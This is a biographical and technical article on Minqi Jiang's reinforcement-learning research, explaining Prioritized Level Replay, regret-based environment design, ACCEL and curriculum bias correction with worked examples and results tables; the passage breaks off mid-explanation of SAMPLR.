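# Minqi Jiang: career and main works in open-ended reinforcement learning

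## Career, from technology startups to UCL, Meta and Google DeepMind

Minqi Jiang is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who works on choosing or automatically generating the environments in which AI agents train. He earned his PhD at University College London (UCL) while holding a joint position at Meta AI. He is best known for Prioritized Level Replay, which picks training environments by how much an agent still seems likely to learn from them, and for the methods that grew out of it. By 2025 he was applying related ideas to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and to AI agents that do machine-learning research. Author databases merge him with a different Minqi Jiang, who publishes on anomaly detection with Songqiao Han and Hailiang Huang.

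### Agents, levels and curricula

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by trial and error. Put the agent in a maze. At each step it observes something, perhaps only the few squares in front of it, then makes a move and receives a reward, which in the simplest maze is 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The rule by which it picks its moves is its policy, often written π(a|o): the probability of taking action a after observing o. A neural network usually computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network so that moves which led to a high total reward become more likely. The usual name for that total is the return:

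G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards worth less than early ones. With γ at 0.99, an agent that reaches the exit on step 10 gets a return of about 0.91, while one that reaches it on step 100 gets about 0.37. The discount therefore encourages the agent to take the short route without a separate instruction.

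A level is one specific maze, with a fixed layout, start and exit. An agent that trains on a single level can earn a perfect return by memorising a sequence of turns, but it will then be useless in the next maze. Training on a hundred mazes helps, but the agent may still do better on those than on mazes it has never seen, and researchers call this difference the generalization gap. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), starts from this weakness. Researchers train agents in simulators because real-world experience costs money and can be dangerous, but the agents overfit to whatever the simulator contains and stop learning once they have mastered it.

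Jiang has two objections to the obvious fix, domain randomization, which draws levels at random from everything the simulator can produce. First, someone must still choose the random distribution, including how dense the walls should be, and that choice is arbitrary. Second, the larger the space of possible levels, the less likely a random draw is to be useful for learning. A 15-by-15 grid in which each square is either wall or floor allows 2²²⁵ layouts, more than 10⁶⁷. Some have no path to the exit, and others have an exit two steps away. An agent that can already walk down a corridor learns almost nothing from either kind.

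The order and frequency with which an agent trains on different levels, called its curriculum, matters a lot. A person could write a curriculum for mazes by hand, with corridors first, then corners, then dead ends. Unsupervised environment design (UED), the subject of Jiang's thesis, automates the curriculum. A program generates or selects levels and measures the agent's performance on them, and is designed to keep their difficulty near the limit of the agent's ability. Researchers then test zero-shot transfer, which is the agent's performance on new levels without further training. Jiang's tests range from mazes to simulated Formula 1 tracks, including icy ones.

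### From startups to a doctorate

Jiang came to research from the technology industry, and that part of his career is the least documented. *Secrets of Deep Reinforcement Learning (Minqi Jiang)* (2023), a nearly three-hour Machine Learning Street Talk interview with Tim Scarfe, opens with Jiang's technology and startup background. It then covers his decision to take a PhD, the lessons he drew from startups, and the balance between serendipity and planning. The published description of the episode names none of the companies, and neither it nor his thesis gives his first degree. The first item on the episode's reading list is *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, in which Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that chasing an ambitious objective directly is often a poor way to reach it.

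Jiang entered AI research after Jakob Foerster, a friend who later became a collaborator, invited him to visit Oxford in August 2018 and encouraged him to "go into AI". Foerster also introduced him to Tim Rocktäschel, who was about to start a new lab at UCL. In his thesis acknowledgements, Jiang compares himself to an unknown director given a Hollywood budget by a seasoned producer, and thanks Rocktäschel for believing in him "well before there was much to go off of".

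The lab was UCL DARK, short for Deciding, Acting and Reasoning with Knowledge. Jiang was its only student for his first year, so Sebastian Riedel took him into UCL's natural language processing group for company. Jiang gives no starting date in the acknowledgements, but he mentions beginning a PhD in a new country during a global pandemic and a first research project with Jelena Luketina and Nantas Nardelli "in the middle of a pandemic", which suggests he started around 2020. There is no record of what he did between the Oxford visit and the PhD.

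Rocktäschel shared the supervision with Edward Grefenstette. Jiang also had a joint affiliation at Meta AI, under an arrangement in which doctoral students belong to both FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, and the university that awards their degree. He credits Riedel and Pierre-Louis Xech with making this possible, and says it largely enabled him to pursue the questions he did. Among the Meta colleagues he thanks are Roberta Raileanu and Andrei Lupu, who were both still writing papers with him in 2025. On GitHub, the site where programmers publish code, five of the six projects displayed on his profile are under Meta's research account. The sixth, under his own name, reimplements a method by which several agents learn to communicate, from a 2016 paper that Foerster led.

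Jiang's profile in the directory of ELLIS, a European network of AI labs, lists him as a PhD student on its industry track from April 1, 2022 to October 1, 2023. Those dates can't cover his whole doctorate, since Prioritized Level Replay dates from 2020–21. In his statement of purpose there, he hopes to start a "co-evolutionary process" in which agents and environments drive each other's development until generally capable AI emerges, a more ambitious goal than his work with mazes suggests.

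In *Minqi Jiang, UCL*, an Imbue podcast interview from his student years, Jiang recalls reading OpenAI's paper on Procgen, a benchmark of video games with program-generated levels, and wondering, "what if we just thought about the environment as your opponent?" Much of his doctoral work follows from taking this idea literally. An agent alone in a maze is then playing a two-player game against whoever builds the maze, and researchers can use game theory to define good play.

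In the same interview, he was also sceptical of much model-based RL, in which the agent learns a predictive model of its surroundings. He believes in the approach, but objected that researchers often have the agent learn a model of a simulator, which is already a perfect model of itself. He said exploration also happens in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of examples, but researchers assume that somebody else has already done it and collected the data. He later made a similar argument that exploration matters for AI in general.

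At some point he visited FLAIR, Foerster's lab at Oxford, and worked with Chris Lu, Benjamin Ellis, Matthew Jackson and others. His thesis is dated September 9, 2023. Its four technical chapters cover Prioritized Level Replay, a more robust version of it, a method called ACCEL that evolves harder levels from easy ones, and a correction for a bias that curricula can introduce. The examiners were Dimitrios Kanoulas and Jeff Clune. Clune co-created POET, an earlier system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that run them, and the thesis directly compares POET with ACCEL.

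### After the doctorate

From this point on, the evidence for Jiang's posts comes mostly from the affiliations listed on papers, which show where someone did the work but are a much less reliable guide to when a job began or ended.

Lucida Labs is the hardest entry to place in Jiang's career. His GitHub profile lists him as a member of an organisation called "lucidalabs", alongside the UCL language group, UCL DARK and FLAIR, but it gives no dates and doesn't show whether he founded the lab, worked for it or only contributed code. He could have spent time there between his thesis and his next Meta papers, but this is a guess.

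By June 2025 Jiang was publishing from Meta again. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can reproduce improvements that people had already found in the training of a small language model. Jiang shares first authorship with Bingchen Zhao and Despoina Magka, and his affiliation is given as Meta. A few months later he was lead author of *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025), which applied the idea of a curriculum to language models that revise their own answers. All three authors give Meta Superintelligence Labs as their affiliation. Meta created that division in 2025 and moved existing AI teams into it, so Jiang's new affiliation may reflect a reorganisation rather than a new job.

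*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that can rewrite the procedure by which they improve themselves. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and its current version is from November 3, 2026. Seven of the eight authors are listed with an institution, including the three who did the work as interns at Meta. Sam Devlin is listed at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Foerster and Tatiana Shavrina at FAIR. Jiang has only a footnote, "Work done at Meta", which suggests that Jiang had left the company by the time of that version. The footnote doesn't state this outright, and it gives no leaving date or new employer.

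Meta is the last employer documented in Jiang's publications. A later move to Google DeepMind is plausible but undocumented. Neither the thesis nor any of these three later papers lists it as his affiliation, and no title, team or starting date there is on record.

### The collaborators

Foerster later co-authored both the speedrunning benchmark and *Hyperagents* with Jiang, who calls Foerster's instinct for getting to the core of a problem "both instructive and terrifying". Jiang says his two supervisors played somewhat different roles. Rocktäschel encouraged ideas that Jiang himself describes as outlandish or impractical. Grefenstette helped improve those ideas in conversation, and his conviction helped get them published.

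The theory in Jiang's thesis owes most to Michael Dennis. Jiang says that Dennis introduced him to the power of decision theory and game theory, and that the thesis's ideas owe much to their discussions. Game theory gives a mathematical way to treat the environment as the agent's opponent. If a level-builder always looks for the levels that maximize the agent's regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, then the agent's best reply is a policy that minimizes its worst-case regret. Dennis had also led the work on PAIRED, an earlier level-generation method that the thesis compares with several of its own.

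Jack Parker-Holder and Mikayel Samvelyan, in Jiang's words, pushed the ideas of the thesis "into new places". Samvelyan followed the same route through UCL and FAIR about a year behind Jiang, also under Rocktäschel. He completed his dissertation, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025), in October 2024, and in it he thanks Jiang, Parker-Holder and Raileanu for mentorship that shaped his research and interests. The dissertation opens with MiniHack, a toolkit for building small tasks out of the dungeon game NetHack, and Jiang's thesis uses MiniHack levels to test ACCEL.

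The dissertation then extends curricula to two-player games, where a level's difficulty also depends on the opponent. A maze full of walls may be easy against a weak opponent and hopeless against a strong one. Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps a population of opponents, each with its own store of levels on which the learning agent has shown high regret, and trains the agent on pairs of opponent and level. He tested whether the pairing was necessary by measuring regret for 16 random levels against every opponent in the population, in a laser tag game and a car racing game. In the examples he shows, combining the level with the highest average regret and the opponent with the highest average regret does not give the pair with the highest regret, so a curriculum over levels alone or opponents alone can miss that pair.

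Later chapters extend the search for weaknesses to football-playing agents and then to language models. Samvelyan's Rainbow Teaming evolves a varied set of prompts that elicit undesirable answers from a language model, and Meta used it to evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

*Hyperagents* lists Foerster at FAIR, and Clune, Jiang's former examiner and a co-author of that paper, at the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. None of these works documents the 2026 posts of Grefenstette, Dennis, Parker-Holder and Samvelyan. Pratty (2026), in *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*, reported in April that Rocktäschel, a UCL professor and former Google DeepMind scientist, had founded the London company with Richard Socher, previously chief scientist at Salesforce. It had about 20 staff and a reported valuation of $4 billion. By the time it emerged from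 stealth, its funding had grown from $500 million to $650 million, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. The company plans to use open-ended algorithms to build AI that improves AI, and later to extend the approach to other sciences.

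## Choosing training levels by learning potential and regret

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) changes only which level the agent plays next, leaving the simulator and the learning algorithm as they are. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) assumes little more than that every level has an identifier, such as its random seed, and that the simulator can return to that level on request. PLR doesn't require difficulty labels or knowledge of how the simulator builds levels.

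### How PLR picks the next level

Before each episode (one attempt at a level), PLR chooses at random between a new level and one the agent has already played. With a finite training set, the chance of a replay equals the share of levels the agent has played so far, so an agent that has played 50 of its 200 levels replays one a quarter of the time. The agent plays the level and learns from it, and PLR records a score.

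The score estimates learning potential, meaning how much the agent would gain from playing the level again. PLR gets it from the agent's own prediction errors. Alongside its policy, the agent learns a value function V(s), which predicts the return it will earn from situation s onward. Every step gives a chance to check that prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If δₜ is positive, the step went better than the agent had predicted. One step is a poor check, because V(sₜ₊₁) is itself only a prediction. PLR therefore adds up the errors from step t to the end of the episode, with less weight on later ones, and averages the size of these sums over all T steps:

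S = (1/T) Σₜ |δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …|

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the weights shrink.

A simple maze example shows why prediction errors can point to useful levels. If the agent earns 1 for reaching the exit, does so with probability p, and V correctly predicts p at the start, then without discounting the error is 1 − p when the agent succeeds and p when it fails. The average size of the error is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is zero for mazes the agent always or never solves and largest for those it solves half the time. Jiang and colleagues call their version of this idea the Value Correction Hypothesis. It depends on V being roughly right, an assumption that later causes problems.

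To choose a replay, PLR ranks the levels by score and mixes two probabilities:

P_S(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) ÷ Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = ageᵢ ÷ Σⱼ ageⱼ

P(i) = (1 − ρ)P_S(i) + ρP_C(i)

P_S favours high scores, and the temperature β controls how strongly. P_C favours stale levels, where a level's age is the number of episodes since the agent last played it. Old scores describe an agent that no longer exists, so PLR has to refresh them now and then. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, three levels might come out like this:

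| Level | Score rank | Age | P_S | P_C | Replay probability P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.071 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 0.273 | 0.357 | 0.30 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 0.182 | 0.571 | 0.30 |

Level C has the lowest score but is as likely to be drawn as B, because the agent hasn't played it for eight episodes. Lowering β to 0.1 raises each 1/rank to the tenth power, so the weights become 1, 1/1,024 and 1/59,049, and level A gets 99.9% of P_S. Jiang and his co-authors used this β with ρ = 0.1 in their main experiment, so about nine replay draws in ten went to the level with the highest score at the time. The top-scoring level changes as the agent improves and PLR updates the scores. In practice, Jiang notes in his thesis, the program usually draws and plays a batch of levels in parallel.

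### The Procgen experiment

For each of the 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, Jiang and colleagues did ten runs, training agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then testing them on unseen levels. In a harder setting, they used 500 levels and 200 million steps. The baseline drew training levels uniformly at random. Of the other comparison methods, TSCL chooses levels by how quickly the agent's returns have been changing, while mixreg and UCB-DrAC alter the training data but don't change how levels are chosen. The table gives average test returns as a percentage of the baseline's.

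| Method | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TSCL | 103.0 | 103.9 |
| mixreg | 113.8 | 110.6 |
| UCB-DrAC | 129.8 | 126.6 |
| PLR | 128.3 | 135.0 |
| UCB-DrAC with PLR | 176.4 | 182.9 |

In the easy setting, PLR alone significantly raised test returns on ten games but significantly cut the generalization gap on only seven. Test returns can rise without the gap narrowing if training returns rise too. UCB-DrAC alone cut the gap on five games, and the two methods together cut it on ten.

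The gains varied widely between games. BigFish, where PLR raised the test return from 3.7 to 10.9, accounts for about 12 of the 28 percentage points of PLR's average improvement, while PLR made no difference on Maze. Dodgeball and BigFish account for about 50 of the combined method's 76 points. PLR needed both scores and staleness, and with either alone it did considerably worse than uniform sampling.

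A second experiment gives better evidence that the order of levels matters. It used grid mazes with locked doors, hidden keys and obstacles, where the number of obstacles to overcome measures a level's difficulty. PLR did not have these difficulty labels, but it shifted from easier levels to harder ones during training. On the larger of these tasks, it took about 4,000 updates to find a useful order. Agents trained with PLR on only 6,000 levels still ended up with higher test returns than agents trained on levels sampled uniformly from all roughly four billion.

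Other researchers quickly adopted the method. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) use its mixture of score and staleness.

### Regret, and an opponent that builds mazes

PLR worked, but it had no theory of what kind of agent it should eventually produce. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) had already given such a theory for a different method. It formally defined UED as a rule that takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. Domain randomization is the simplest such rule, since it ignores the policy. Another rule picks the levels on which the agent earns the least reward, but it ends up selecting mazes with no path to the exit.

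Their alternative uses regret. Write U(π, θ) for the average return of policy π on level θ, and π*_θ for the best policy for that level:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

An agent that earns 0.3 in a maze where 0.9 is possible has a regret of 0.6. In a maze with no path to the exit its regret is zero, because nobody could have done better. A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

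π_MMR ∈ argmin_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

Dennis and colleagues proved that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided two conditions hold. Some policy must be able to do this, and rewards must fall into a success range and a failure range, each narrower than the gap between them. Failing where success was possible then always produces more regret than succeeding with a low reward. The reward condition is quite strict. Jiang's later maze experiments gave a reward of 1 − T/250 for reaching the exit on step T, so a very slow success received almost the same reward as a failure, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

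Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks. An adversary builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, both try to solve it. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this difference, and the protagonist trains to reduce it. The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, since both agents fail. If faster solutions receive more reward, the adversary does best by building the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the mazes have to get harder as the protagonist improves.

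On two difficult mazes designed by people, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials, while agents trained with domain randomization never succeeded. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this comparison favored PAIRED because the domain randomization baseline was limited to 25 wall blocks per maze. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. Dennis was a joint first author of both this paper and the PAIRED paper.

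### Robust PLR and its guarantee

"Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design" (2021) fits PLR and PAIRED into one framework, dual curriculum design. A generator makes new levels, a curator chooses which old ones to replay, and a student learns from both. PAIRED uses a trained generator and has no curator, while PLR generates levels at random and relies on its curator to select useful ones.

Analyzing PLR as a game exposed a flaw. The agent trains partly on random levels, which can pull it away from a minimax regret policy. Jiang and colleagues constructed an example, illustrated here with half the training on curated levels and a best possible return of 1. Two rare levels each reward a different specialist skill with 1 point, and both skills are useless elsewhere. An agent that picks one of the two skills by coin flip has a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. Generalist policies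 earn slightly more than 0.25 points on all the ordinary levels. Because random levels are nearly all ordinary, the generalists score slightly higher in training, and the agent can settle on a mixture of them whose regret on the rare levels is almost 0.75.

Their fix was to train on less data. In robust PLR, written PLR⊥, the agent still plays new levels so that PLR can score them, but it updates its policy only after replays. The argument that this leads to a minimax regret policy has four premises:

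1. Only replayed levels change the policy, and the agent ends up with the highest average return possible on the mix of levels it replays.
2. The curator replays only levels on which the agent's true regret is highest, out of every level the generator can produce.
3. The best possible return on a level doesn't depend on the agent, so each point of return it gains takes a point off its regret. The agent and the curator are therefore in a zero-sum game.
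4. The game has reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

If the agent's average regret at that point is R, then no level gives it a regret above R, because the curator would otherwise switch to that level. Any other policy must have an average regret of at least R on the same mix of levels, because the agent would otherwise switch to that policy. The other policy's regret is therefore at least R on some level. Since no other policy has a lower worst-case regret than the agent's, the agent's policy is minimax regret.

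The paper proves a weaker result for ordinary PLR. If the agent replays levels with probability p, its worst-case regret is within 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns of the optimum. The experiments use p = 0.5, where this margin equals the entire range, so the result guarantees nothing.

REPAIRED, a further variant, replaces the random generator with PAIRED's adversary. It gives each of PAIRED's two agents its own replay buffer and trains them only on replayed levels. At equilibrium, it has the same guarantee as PLR⊥.

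### Mazes and Formula 1 tracks

Jiang and colleagues tested the methods on mazes with at most 25 blocks, where agents trained for 250 million steps, and on a driving game in which the agent sees only pixels. The maze column below gives average returns on eight kinds of unseen maze. The driving column covers 20 tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits, where a full lap earns 1,000 points minus a small time penalty.

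| Method | Generator | Trains on | Mazes | Formula 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Random | New levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | Adversary | New levels | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | Adversary | Replays | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | Random | Both | 0.5 | 408 |
| PLR⊥ | Random | Replays | 0.6 | 534 |

PLR⊥ got these results with half as many policy updates as PLR. When it trained for 500 million steps, to match PLR's number of updates, its maze average rose to 0.7. Its agents had learned roughly the right-hand rule, which is to follow one wall until you get out. With a 50-block budget, though, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved nearly all the test mazes after 500 million steps. Selecting levels helps most when random levels are rarely challenging, and random levels with 50 blocks were often challenging.

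PAIRED collapsed on the race tracks. Its adversary found simple tracks that suited the antagonist, and the protagonist eventually couldn't drive even the game's original, easier tracks. PLR⊥ also had a higher average score than AttentionAgent, the strongest earlier agent for this game, which averaged 477 after more than 400 times as many training steps. But only one trained copy of AttentionAgent was available to test, and it scored higher than PLR⊥ on ten of the 20 tracks.

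### Do the scores measure regret?

The guarantee requires true regret, which can be calculated only if the best policy for every level is known. PLR⊥ therefore uses one of two estimates. Positive value loss is PLR's original score with the negative sums set to zero. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is the highest return the agent has earned on the level so far, minus the return it now predicts.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both measures on a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. They sorted 2,500 levels by how often the agent solved them. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, though a measure of regret should fall. Positive value loss correlated weakly with what they call learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. On average, agents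 could already solve the supposedly high-regret levels in their PLR buffers about 85% of the time.

They suspect the value function is the cause, and the simple maze from earlier supports this. If the agent's value predictions were perfect, positive value loss at the first step would average exactly p(1 − p), and MaxMC would give 1 − p, the true regret, for any maze the agent has solved at least once. But the robot sees little of its surroundings, so its predictions are poor.

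The curator did very well when Rutherford and colleagues gave it near-exact regret and only solvable levels, which is good evidence that the theory is sound and the regret estimates are at fault. For practical use, they proposed Sampling For Learnability, which tries thousands of random levels, measures the agent's success rate p on each, and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p). It beat PLR on all four of their test domains, most clearly on the levels where each method performed worst. However, it needs many extra trial runs and works only where the outcome is either success or failure.

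Mead, Lacerda and colleagues argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that both estimates also miss the hardest levels. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than it predicted, which rarely happens on a hard level. If the agent solves a maze 5% of the time, its regret is 0.95, but its positive value loss is only about 0.05, even with perfect predictions. MaxMC needs at least one success, and the agent has only a 40% chance of getting one in ten attempts at that maze.

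Their replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage, measures missed chances. For example, an agent's predicted return jumps when it walks up to the exit. If it then wanders off, the drop from that peak counts as regret. Overoptimistic predictions could give impossible levels a high score, so any level the agent has never solved gets zero, but this also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent.

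The new estimate was tested on mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent must fetch a key first. PLR did extremely poorly with either of the old estimates, but with the new one it beat every other existing method, including Sampling For Learnability, which also did poorly. In larger mazes, this version of PLR fell well behind the paper's learned generator, because random generation seldom produces a maze in which the key matters. The learned generator takes about four times as long to train.

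Foerster co-authored the PLR⊥ paper and both critiques, so much of this criticism comes from people close to the original work.

### When worst-case regret can fall no further

Perfect regret estimates would create a different problem, which Beukman, Coward, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. For example, a corridor may end in a junction, with the goal to the left or the right and no clue which. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and -1 for a wrong one. The agent can only guess, for an average reward of 0, so its regret is 1 on both versions of the level and training cannot reduce it. In ordinary mazes the reward is at most 0.9, so regret never exceeds 0.9. A curator that maximizes regret will therefore replay the junctions forever, and the agent may never learn to solve a maze, even though its policy is still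 minimax regret.

The remedy is to play the game in rounds. After the first round, the agent's behaviour is frozen in every situation that can arise on the levels the curator chose. Those levels are then removed, and a new curator looks for the highest regret among the rest. Beukman and colleagues proved that each round keeps the agent's regret the same on the earlier levels and can't increase its maximum regret on the remaining ones. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with a few replay buffers in sequence.

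In one test, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and on some levels it could see the answer. PLR⊥ with exact regret trained the agent almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden, and the agent then failed even when the answer was visible. An agent trained with ReMiDi did just as well on hidden answers and got every visible answer right. In a simulated walking task, some levels required an arbitrary action that the agent couldn't know. With a four-legged robot, ReMiDi scored 257 and PLR⊥ scored −50.

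"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" uses tests designed to produce stagnation, and says stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that inaccurate regret estimates partly hide it, so better estimates could make it more common. ReMiDi also has to know whether a given sequence of events could have happened on an earlier level, which is often impractical.

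The same issue arises in newer work on language models. *SPADE* (2026) rewards an environment designer based on the regret of a reasoning agent. It proves that the agent has zero regret on every environment at any equilibrium where neither side randomizes. But its assumptions guarantee that a single policy can be optimal on all environments, which the two junctions make impossible.

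## Evolving harder levels and correcting the bias of a curriculum

PLR can choose only among the levels that its random generator produces. This works as long as useful levels are common, but as the agent improves, it needs more complex levels, which the generator rarely produces. For example, a maze with one long winding route needs dozens of walls in the right places. If the generator produces such a maze, PLR can replay it but can't make similar ones.

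### Building on levels that worked

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added a way to make more of them. Their method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), is PLR⊥ with an editing step:

1. A generator makes a simple level, such as an empty room. The agent plays it without learning, and ACCEL stores it if its estimated regret is high enough.
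2. In most rounds, ACCEL instead replays a stored level, and the agent trains on it.
3. ACCEL then makes a few small changes to a replayed level, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
4. The agent plays the edited level without learning, and ACCEL stores it if its score is high enough.

The edits add up over many rounds. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so editing one good level should produce many others. Edits that make a level trivial or impossible do little harm, since these levels should get low scores and drop out.

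One lava grid, for example, began as a small room with a direct path to the goal. Successive edits added lava along the path until only a narrow corridor was left, then filled the corridor, so the agent had to find a way around. Parker-Holder and colleagues also followed a maze through 63 generations of edits and used it to test four copies of the agent saved at different points in training. All four could solve generation 27, and the earliest copy had the most left to learn from it. Only the two latest copies did well on generation 63.

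Edits also produce levels that look alike but need different solutions. Three mazes with a common ancestor gave the agent nearly the same first view but had different open routes to the goal. An agent can't solve all three by memorising one response to that view, so it has to explore.

### Lava, mazes and rough terrain

The lava experiment used a 7-by-7 grid that the agent could see in full. Touching lava ended the episode with no reward, which made random exploration risky. Domain randomization and PLR⊥ trained on grids with up to 20 lava tiles, while ACCEL started from empty rooms. The maze experiment used 15-by-15 grids. The random generator placed up to 60 wall blocks, and ACCEL again started from empty rooms.

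In the third experiment, a simulated two-legged robot called BipedalWalker had to cross stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Eight numbers described the terrain, and each edit raised or lowered one of them by a set amount.

| Test | Domain randomization | PLR⊥ | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grids with 10 tiles (1 is best) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Lava grids with 20 tiles (1 is best) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
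| Twelve kinds of unseen maze, share solved | 62% | 71% | 90% |
| Six walking tests, average return | 61 | 103 | 203 |

The lava results come from only five runs per method. On a human-designed lava course, ACCEL scored 0.05, no better than domain randomization. In much larger mazes, ACCEL agents still outperformed PLR⊥ agents, reaching the goal in 53% of trials on 51-by-51 grids, compared with 25% for PLR⊥. On 101-by-101 grids, the rates fell to 8% and 4%.

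Much of the gain comes from editing. In a shorter maze experiment, ACCEL solved 79% of the test mazes using random edits. When Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edits with the same number of extra random levels, it solved 58%. When they used a neural network trained to make edits that raised the score, it solved 74%.

Starting simple made almost no difference in mazes, where ACCEL solved 88% even when it began with random levels. It mattered much more for walking, where beginning with random terrain cut the average return from 203 to 141. The robot loses 100 points for falling, so on very hard terrain it may learn to stand still instead of trying to walk. But the simplest layout isn't always the easiest. Jiang gives the example of hide-and-seek, where an empty room leaves nowhere to hide.

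### What ACCEL matched in POET

POET, the earlier system that Clune co-created, also evolves obstacle courses for BipedalWalker, but it trains a population of agents, each specialized for its own course. It needs hand-set limits on how well an agent may score on a new course, and it gives novel courses a bonus. ACCEL trains one agent and chooses courses using only estimated regret.

Parker-Holder and colleagues compared ACCEL with POET's published results because rerunning POET would have taken too much compute. They used POET's thresholds for stump height, pit width and ground roughness, and called a course extremely challenging if it passed all three. The share of ACCEL's stored levels that met this standard grew during training. In the main walking experiment, ACCEL trained for 2.07 billion steps, less than 0.5% of POET's total.

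ACCEL therefore matched the difficulty of POET's courses with far less compute, but its agent could not reliably cross them. The agent completed 12% of new extremely challenging courses, compared with 1% for PLR⊥. On six terrain settings taken from courses that POET's specialists had solved, its average success rate ranged from zero to 12%. This test was harder than POET's because each POET specialist had to solve only one fixed course, while ACCEL's agent faced a new course with the same settings every time. ACCEL's agent is the better choice unless the exact course is known in advance.

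### When a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

Any curriculum changes how often situations occur in training. This can mislead the agent when an important fact is hidden from it, a problem that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call curriculum-induced covariate shift. The agent has to guess the hidden fact θ from what it has seen so far, the history τ:

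P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) × P(τ | θ)

The curriculum changes P(θ), the probability of θ before the agent has observed anything. This changed probability affects the agent's decisions unless the history reveals θ.

In their fruit-choice task, the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct on each level, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple pays 3, a correct banana pays 10, and the wrong fruit pays nothing. In reality the apple is correct 70% of the time. Suppose a curriculum raises this to 80%:

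| Policy | Average reward at the true 70% | Average reward at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Always eat the apple | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| Always eat the banana | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |

Eating the apple becomes the best choice once it is correct more than 10/13 of the time, or about 77%. An agent trained on levels where the apple is correct 80% of the time learns to eat apples and then loses 0.9 points per level in the real task.

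A curriculum based on regret tends to cause such flips. If the agent always eats bananas, its regret is 3 on apple levels and zero on banana levels, so the curriculum replays apple levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret is 10 on banana levels, so the curriculum switches back to banana levels.

Even without these swings, minimax regret is the wrong goal here. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret eats the banana 10/13 of the time and has a regret of about 2.3 on both kinds of level. At the true odds, it averages about 2.8 points, less than the 3.0 from always eating the banana.

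In the experiment, PLR⊥ did worst, and its training odds swung widely. Domain randomization had the right odds but no curriculum to help the agent learn to kick down the locked doors and get through the rooms. Its average return levelled off at around 1. A simple fix gave the best results. The curriculum chose the number of rooms, but the correct fruit was always drawn at the true odds. That agent learned to eat the banana whenever it got through the rooms.

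Jiang's thesis chapter on this problem is titled "Aligning Curricula", where "aligning" means matching the agent's decisions to the true distribution of situations, not to human values.

### Correcting the odds with SAMPLR

Sampling the hidden fact at its true probability works for fruit because the fruit matters only at the end. But a driver can't see black ice on a race track, can't brake or accelerate on it, and has to deal with its effects for the rest of the lap. If ice is rare, a curriculum that can't choose icy tracks gives the agent little practice on ice, while one that can choose them may teach the agent that ice is common and make it drive too slowly everywhere.

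SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step it does the following:

1. It works out how likely ice is on the rest of the track, from the true odds and the ice on the tiles the car has already crossed.
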